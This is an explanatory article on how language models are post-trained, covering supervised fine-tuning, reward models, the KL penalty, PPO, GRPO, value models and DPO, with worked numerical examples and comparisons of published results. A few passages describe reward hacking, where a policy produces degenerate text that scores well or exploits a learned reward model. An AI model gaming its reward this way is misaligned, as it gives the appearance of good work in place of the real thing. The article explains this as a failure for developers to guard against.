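# From reinforcement learning to direct preference optimisation: how language models are aligned after pretraining

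## How a language model is adjusted after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a large body of documents to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Llama 3's training text, for example, contained more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). In post-training, also known as alignment or fine-tuning, developers adjust the pretrained network so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to some standard of conduct.

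The second stage is necessary because a pretrained network only continues text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. Both models produce the right name but differ in which continuation is probable, and post-training changes those probabilities.

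Some methods train the model to imitate good answers. Others train it on records of which answers people preferred. The methods that need the most compute have the model write its own answers and reinforce those that score well.

### The model as a policy

Given a prompt $x$, a language model defines a probability for every possible response $y$. Reinforcement learning has a name for such a distribution over actions, a policy, and the usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Since the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

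$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens the product is close to zero, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

Training pushes such log-probabilities up or down. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Training multiplies this gradient by a number, called the gradient coefficient, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. The step makes $y$ more likely if the coefficient is positive and less likely if it is negative. Much of the argument about post-training methods is about how each one sets this coefficient. Every step also affects other responses. The probabilities of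 all responses sum to one, so whatever one response gains, others lose. All responses also share the same parameters, so an update on one changes the probabilities of responses that nobody has looked at.

### Demonstrations, preferences and scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest case. Its data are pairs of a prompt and a good response $y^\star$, written by a person or by a stronger model, and its loss is the negative log-probability of those responses:

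$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of every token in every demonstration and weights all tokens equally. The loss uses no examples of bad answers.

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. This format is appealing because judging responses is easier than writing them. As Lambert points out, most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece.

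Methods that score responses need a reward, a single number for each response, and there are two common sources. One is a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that developers fit to preference data so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a judge would choose:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with a gap of zero are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring response is preferred about 88% of the time. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change how well the scores fit the data, so preferences don't determine the zero point of the scale.

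The other source is an automatic checker. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a piece of code with tests, a program can return 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A learned reward can score almost anything people have opinions about, but it only approximates those opinions and makes errors. A checker is far more reliable on what it tests, but it can be used only where a program can check whether a response is correct, and it doesn't score anything else about the response.

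### What training maximises

With a reward in hand, the standard goal is a high average reward, minus a charge for moving away from where training began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the network, usually as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For a given prompt, it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy gives high probability to responses that were improbable under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

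The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Lambert warns in *Lecture 3* of the same course that, without such a penalty, training can lead to degenerate or repetitive text that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers fitted the reward model to ordinary responses, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text for which the scores are meaningful.

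The objective has an exact solution for each prompt, so it is easy to calculate how strongly $\beta$ constrains the policy. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better response ends up with a probability of 73% at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at any $\beta$.

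A checker has fewer flaws to exploit than a reward model, and many developers who train on verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without it. His team tested the penalty on TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses $\beta = 0$. Most of the theory still starts from the penalised objective.

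### The policy gradient

Maximising average reward looks awkward at first. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so a change in $\theta$ changes which responses turn up, and there are far too many possible responses to list. The way round this is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$. For a single prompt, leaving the penalty aside:

$$
\begin{aligned}
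\nabla_\theta J &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \\
&= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is an average over responses from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling some responses, scoring them, multiplying each response's gradient by its score, and taking the mean. The derivation doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the score can come from a person or a suite of software tests as well as from a neural network.

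Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced updates of this form under the name REINFORCE and proved that on average they point uphill. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the policy gradient theorem, a version for general sequences of decisions. In a language model the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The theorem then reads

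$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward to expect, on average, once the model has produced token $a_t$ at that point.

### Baselines and the advantage

The sampled estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, with rewards of 10 and 9. A single parameter trades one off against the other, with a log-probability gradient of +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. Sampling the better response gives an update of +5, and sampling the worse one gives −4.5. The mean, 0.25, is correct, but half of all samples move the parameter far in the wrong direction because the worse response still has a positive reward.

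Now subtract 9.5 from both rewards. The better response gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the worse gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, and the noise is gone. A number that one subtracts in this way is a baseline, $b$. It leaves the average update alone because its own contribution averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

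We can pull $b$ out of the sum only if it is independent of the sampled response, as Williams stated. It may depend on the prompt and, for token-level updates, on the tokens so far. For the same reason, the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward does not affect the gradient on average. Differentiating the penalty term produces an extra piece that vanishes by the same argument, leaving the ordinary policy gradient with $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r$.

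The proof promises nothing about variance. A baseline of −10 in the example would give updates of +10 and −9.5, about twice the original spread. Sutton and colleagues recommended the best available estimate of $V(s)$, the reward to expect from state $s$ before the next action. With that choice the coefficient becomes the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same point. For a whole response, it is the reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. If the policy always answers a problem correctly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

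Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so each method estimates it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second large network, called a value model or critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's mean. Sutton and colleagues believed that a learned value function was probably essential for fast learning. GRPO's popularity is some evidence that language models are an exception, or at least that drawing more samples can reduce noise as much as a learned value function does.

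### Where the responses come from

The derivation assumed that responses come from $\pi_\theta$ itself, but training methods vary widely in how closely they meet that assumption. Online training, such as PPO, samples new responses from the model as it changes. Offline training uses a fixed dataset. The main example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to preference pairs collected beforehand.

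The stricter term *on-policy* applies only to data from the policy that the next update will change, such as a batch of responses on which the model has not yet been trained. The first step on a batch changes the model's parameters, so any further step on that batch is slightly off-policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four steps per batch as common practice. PPO compensates for the mismatch by weighting each token, within limits, by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it.

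An online run is seldom perfectly on-policy. Large systems are further off-policy because they generate responses on some machines and train on others, and the generating machines use weights that are at least one update old. Engineers accept this lag because a reasoning model can generate 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for one answer, and waiting for the slowest answer in a batch leaves most of the hardware idle. An offline dataset can start out on-policy if the starting model generated the responses, but it becomes off-policy as training changes the model.

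### What each method has to run

The table lists the components each method needs during training. Rejection sampling falls between imitation and reinforcement. It samples several responses to each prompt, scores them and then runs SFT on the best.

| Method | Fresh samples | Reward model or checker | Value model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | No | No |
| DPO | No | No | No | Yes |
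| Rejection sampling | Yes, in rounds | Yes | No | No |
| REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | No | Only for the KL penalty |
| GRPO | Yes, a group per prompt | Yes | No | Only for the KL penalty |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the KL penalty |

PPO with a learned reward and a penalty uses four large networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. GRPO with a checker and no penalty uses only the policy, but it has to generate many more responses per prompt.

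These methods may differ only in how they estimate reward and advantage. Lambert writes in the textbook that policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and keep updates stable. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) brings SFT under the same formula, and *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds DPO. If the claim also holds in practice, choosing a method means choosing how accurately to estimate one coefficient and what resources to spend on the estimate. But another difference in the table, most obviously the use of fresh samples, may change what a model learns even when the coefficients are equally good.

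## The case for full reinforcement learning with a learned reward and a value model

Full reinforcement learning is one of the oldest approaches to post-training and the most expensive. Its advocates hold that developers should fit an explicit reward model to human judgments, train the policy on fresh responses scored by that model, and train a value model alongside the policy. They expect the reward model to be able to score responses nobody has labelled, and the value model to allow updates that treat the good and bad parts of a response differently.

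### InstructGPT

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the model's responses. The datasets were tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. They contained about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000, without human labels, for PPO.

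Labellers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but that figure includes the effect of SFT. They preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT in about 73% of comparisons, which is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added. PPO also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, and the team limited the damage by mixing in gradients from pretraining text.

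### Fitting the reward model

The usual formula for preferences, in which the gap between two rewards sets the probability of each choice, is the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng and colleagues derive it from an assumption about judges. A judge perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. Developers then choose the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

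$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big]$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and the average runs over the recorded pairs.

A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly by the same gap, the loss is 2.13 and its gradient with respect to the gap is about seven times as large.

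InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs to compare. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. It predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied its training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the reward model probably had little room to improve on this measure.

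### One round of PPO

A round of PPO begins with the policy generating a response to each prompt in a batch. Call the policy at this moment $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward model scores each finished response once, at the last token $T$, but the KL penalty applies at every token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T \end{cases}$$

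Over the whole response, these terms add up to the reward minus the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that is twice as likely as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Lambert points out that PPO penalises each token for its own drift from the reference model. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which uses the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline, applies the response's total penalty to every token.

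The next task is to turn rewards into advantages. The value model gives a prediction $V(s_t)$ before each token, and the temporal-difference error records how much the prediction changed, plus any reward that arrived:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into a single estimate, which they tested on simulated walking robots:

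$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors receive. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has low variance but is biased whenever the value model is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$. The value model is then only a baseline, so its errors don't bias the gradient, but the estimate has higher variance because it depends on every later sampled token.

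### Advantage estimation on three tokens

Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty and $\gamma = 1$. The value model predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before the first, second and third tokens. The value after the last token is 0 because no reward remains.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
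| Temporal-difference error | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For $\lambda = 0.95$, we work backwards. Token 3 has 0.6, token 2 has −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.27, and token 1 has 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.27 ≈ 0.46.

Token 2 shows the trade-off. According to the value model, it cut the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4, so training at $\lambda = 0$ makes it less likely, even though this response succeeded. Training at $\lambda = 1$ makes it more likely. If the predictions are right, 40% of responses that continue from token 2 succeed and give it an advantage of +0.3 at $\lambda = 1$, while the other 60% fail and give it −0.7. The mean is −0.3, the same as at $\lambda = 0$, but it takes many responses to reach it. Now suppose the true chance of success after token 2 is 0.9 instead of 0.4. The correct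 advantage is then +0.2. At $\lambda = 0$ every sample still gives −0.3, so more samples don't correct the error. The $\lambda = 1$ estimate for token 2 doesn't use the faulty prediction.

### The clipped update

Because PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, it weights each token by the importance ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

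$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

On the first step every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. On later steps, clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it loses its gradient above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.07, it still gets its full gradient, so training can undo the mistake.

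During the same steps, a squared-error loss trains the value model to predict the rewards that followed each token. Then the policy samples a new batch and the process repeats.

### What the value model costs

The reward model and the reference model are frozen, so they need memory only for their weights. The policy and the value model are being trained, so they also need memory for gradients and optimiser state. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, dropping the value model cuts a run's memory use by close to half. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the value model's memory use to its need to match the policy in capacity. InstructGPT is a counterexample, since its value model was initialised from the 6-billion-parameter reward model and used to train a policy nearly thirty times as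 large.

Accuracy is the harder problem. When developers moved PPO from short chat replies to long chains of reasoning, the responses often became shorter and less accurate. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced this to two common settings.

One problem was starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it gives unfinished ones low scores because they are incomplete. The copy therefore underestimates the final reward near the beginning of a response, which makes early tokens appear better than expected by a wider margin than later ones. Training on these margins, called advantages, favours early tokens over later ones, so the policy learns to write shorter responses.

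The other was $\lambda = 0.95$, a default from robotics and video games. The reward arrives at the last token, and its weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token before that, so a hundred tokens earlier 0.6% of it is left. There, the value model's training targets consist almost entirely of its own earlier predictions, so training does little to correct them.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions settled. They then used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. The score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

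### What advocates hope to gain

The main argument for repairing value models rather than dropping them is that they can assign credit to individual tokens. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trigonometry problem. The policy correctly reached $\sin^2 x = 0$, then claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The chance of a correct final answer, estimated by sampling continuations before and after the claim, fell by 0.99. A method that gives one advantage to the whole response penalises the correct step as much as the false claim. A good value model would separate them after a single response, whereas training without one has to average over many responses that share the step but not the error. In a longer response, a single error can cause more correct steps to be penalised. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds the caveat that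 the quality of the value function directly determines how efficiently PPO trains.

The other argument is that human comparisons are expensive, but a reward model fitted to them can score any number of new responses to new prompts. InstructGPT, for example, used its reward model to score responses to 31,000 unlabelled prompts. A reward model can also score responses the policy writes late in training, which may look unlike anything in the original comparisons, although those scores are less trustworthy and the policy can learn to exploit them.

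### PPO against DPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was for a time the best-known experimental support for full reinforcement learning. It compared PPO with DPO when DPO led many academic benchmarks. The paper begins with a theoretical objection to DPO. Suppose there are three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two responses. A policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving them probabilities of 0.1 and 0 and putting the remaining 0.9 on the third response, which nobody has judged. PPO's objective rules this policy out, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response with zero reference probability.

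They then trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against an iterative form of DPO, which generates new responses and labels them with a reward model, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. The gaps were much larger on competitive programming. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of CodeContest problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO. It solved none after ordinary DPO, which left it writing meaningless code.

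PPO needed careful tuning to perform well. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6%, and PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered that to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

These results are limited evidence for combining a learned reward with a value model. On the programming tasks, the reward came from test cases rather than a learned model. Xu and colleagues also did not test PPO without a value model. PPO differed from DPO in using fresh samples, explicit scores and a value model, and any of these could explain its lead.

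### Repairing the value model

More direct evidence came from ByteDance a year later. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept the two repairs for long responses and added five more changes. One sets $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, which gives 0.9 for 200 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, while plain PPO scored 5. Other teams had reported 47 for GRPO and 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

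The team also removed each change in turn. The score was 11 without the value model's preliminary training, 33 without the separate $\lambda$ settings, and 45 without the length rule. All three scores were below that of GRPO, which has no value model, though the last was only slightly below. About 6 points of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO came from an extra imitation loss on correct responses, which DAPO lacks and which is unrelated to the value model.

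*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) soon questioned, on theoretical grounds, how faithfully any value model can represent long reasoning. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for this doubt in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They froze a policy so that the correct values stayed fixed, then trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict them, ten times at each size. Larger models were no more accurate, and results varied sharply between random seeds. They suggest that a single pass through a network does too little computation to judge a half-finished proof. Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reasons in writing about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard value model and 12.5% for chance.

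Wang and colleagues tested whether a standard value model's predictions at least move in the same direction as the chance of success. They estimated the true chance by sampling 128 continuations from each of nine points in a response. During PPO training, agreement fell from 50% to 46%, no better than guessing. This undercuts the main argument for PPO. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference between two neighbouring tokens' advantages is exactly the change in predicted value between them, so if the direction of that change is random, the relative credit given to the tokens is random too.

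Their remedy, TPPO, relies on Bayes' rule. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success. Each token multiplies the odds of success by its likelihood in successful responses divided by its likelihood in failed ones. A token nine times as likely in successful responses as in failed ones raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9. A standard value model predicts each value separately, while TPPO's value model outputs one number per token and adds these up to get the log-odds.

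### Whether a group average does as well

Opponents of the value model reply that averaging the rewards of several responses gives a good enough baseline with much less trouble. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$. It came close at $\lambda = 1$, but only after extra tuning and with a second large network to train. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes two projects in which PPO worked well at $\lambda = 1$. PPO significantly outperformed GRPO in Logic-RL, and plain PPO trained stably in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

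The 2026 experiments compare the options under the same conditions. The figures are average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The two teams used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | GRPO | PPO, standard value model | New value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 (GenAC) |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 (TPPO) |
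| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 (TPPO) |

With a standard value model, PPO and GRPO score within about a point of each other, even though Shan and colleagues gave their value model the preliminary training that had fixed PPO in 2025. VAPO did no better when Wang and colleagues tested it, scoring 37.6 on the larger model. On this evidence, the opponents are right about the value models that most developers have used.

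The new designs reopen the question of whether to use a value model, and they differ in how much compute they need. GenAC scores 1.7 points higher than GRPO but uses about 2.1 times the compute of standard PPO per iteration. TPPO outscores GRPO by 6.2 points on the smaller model and 7.4 on the larger, without extra sampling. It also works with a single response per prompt, where there is no group to average, and scored 44.9 in that setting on the 8-billion-parameter model.

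It is less clear that better token-level credit explains the gain. In a controlled test with a frozen policy, TPPO's value model got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard one trained with the same loss. The comparison with GRPO also covers only models trained on mathematics problems, though TPPO's lead carried over to general reasoning benchmarks, by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 4.5 on the larger. In the coding experiments, Wang and colleagues compared TPPO only with PPO, which had lowered the model's scores on two of the five benchmarks.

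## The case for fitting preferences directly

PPO with a learned reward uses human preferences only to fit a reward model, then needs a second stage, which takes more compute, to turn that model into a policy. DPO removes the second stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a loss on the policy itself can be derived from the usual penalised objective by algebra alone. Training is then much like SFT, with ordinary gradient descent on recorded preference pairs.

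### From the objective to a loss

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \\
&= -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}
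\end{aligned}
$$

The last denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The formula is older than language models, and Zeng and colleagues trace it to theories of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

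Nobody can train with this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for one it makes less likely. The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains two policies and no reward. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices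 as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the loss developers use to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. Because the policy defines the implicit reward, fitting the reward also fits the policy, and developers don't need to search for one afterwards.

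### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability × exp(r/β) | 3.695 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Optimal probability | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| Implicit reward | 0.283 | −0.717 | −0.717 |

The third row sums to $Z = 4.195$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. Each implicit reward is below the true reward by the same amount, $\beta \log Z = 0.717$, so the implicit rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

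DPO starts from judges' comparisons instead of the rewards. If the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A to B 73% of the time. Over many such comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1, which requires A to be 12.3 times as likely as B. Comparisons with C determine its probability in the same way. DPO therefore reaches the policy in the table without calculating $Z$ or sampling a response.

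The constant 0.717 is also the highest value the objective can reach for this prompt, so it acts as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO can be unstable because it has to estimate this kind of baseline, with a value model or a cruder method. DPO doesn't need the baseline because it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is

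$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step down this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with equal weight. The weight depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair. At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is $0.5\beta$. The weight falls to about $0.12\beta$ when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises to about $0.88\beta$ when it is 2 lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

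At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 2 requires the log-ratios to differ by 20, which shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 485 million. Because log-ratios add up over tokens, a 10% rise in the probability of each token is enough to produce this shift in a 200-token response. Long responses can therefore reach large gaps with small changes per token. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the standard range for $\beta$ but uses 0.001 to 0.1 for long chains of reasoning.

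DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, so it assigns credit to individual tokens no more precisely than a method that gives the whole response one advantage.

### IPO and preferences that look certain

DPO and reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model have the same optimum under fairly weak conditions. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that this holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is incorrect, provided that some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

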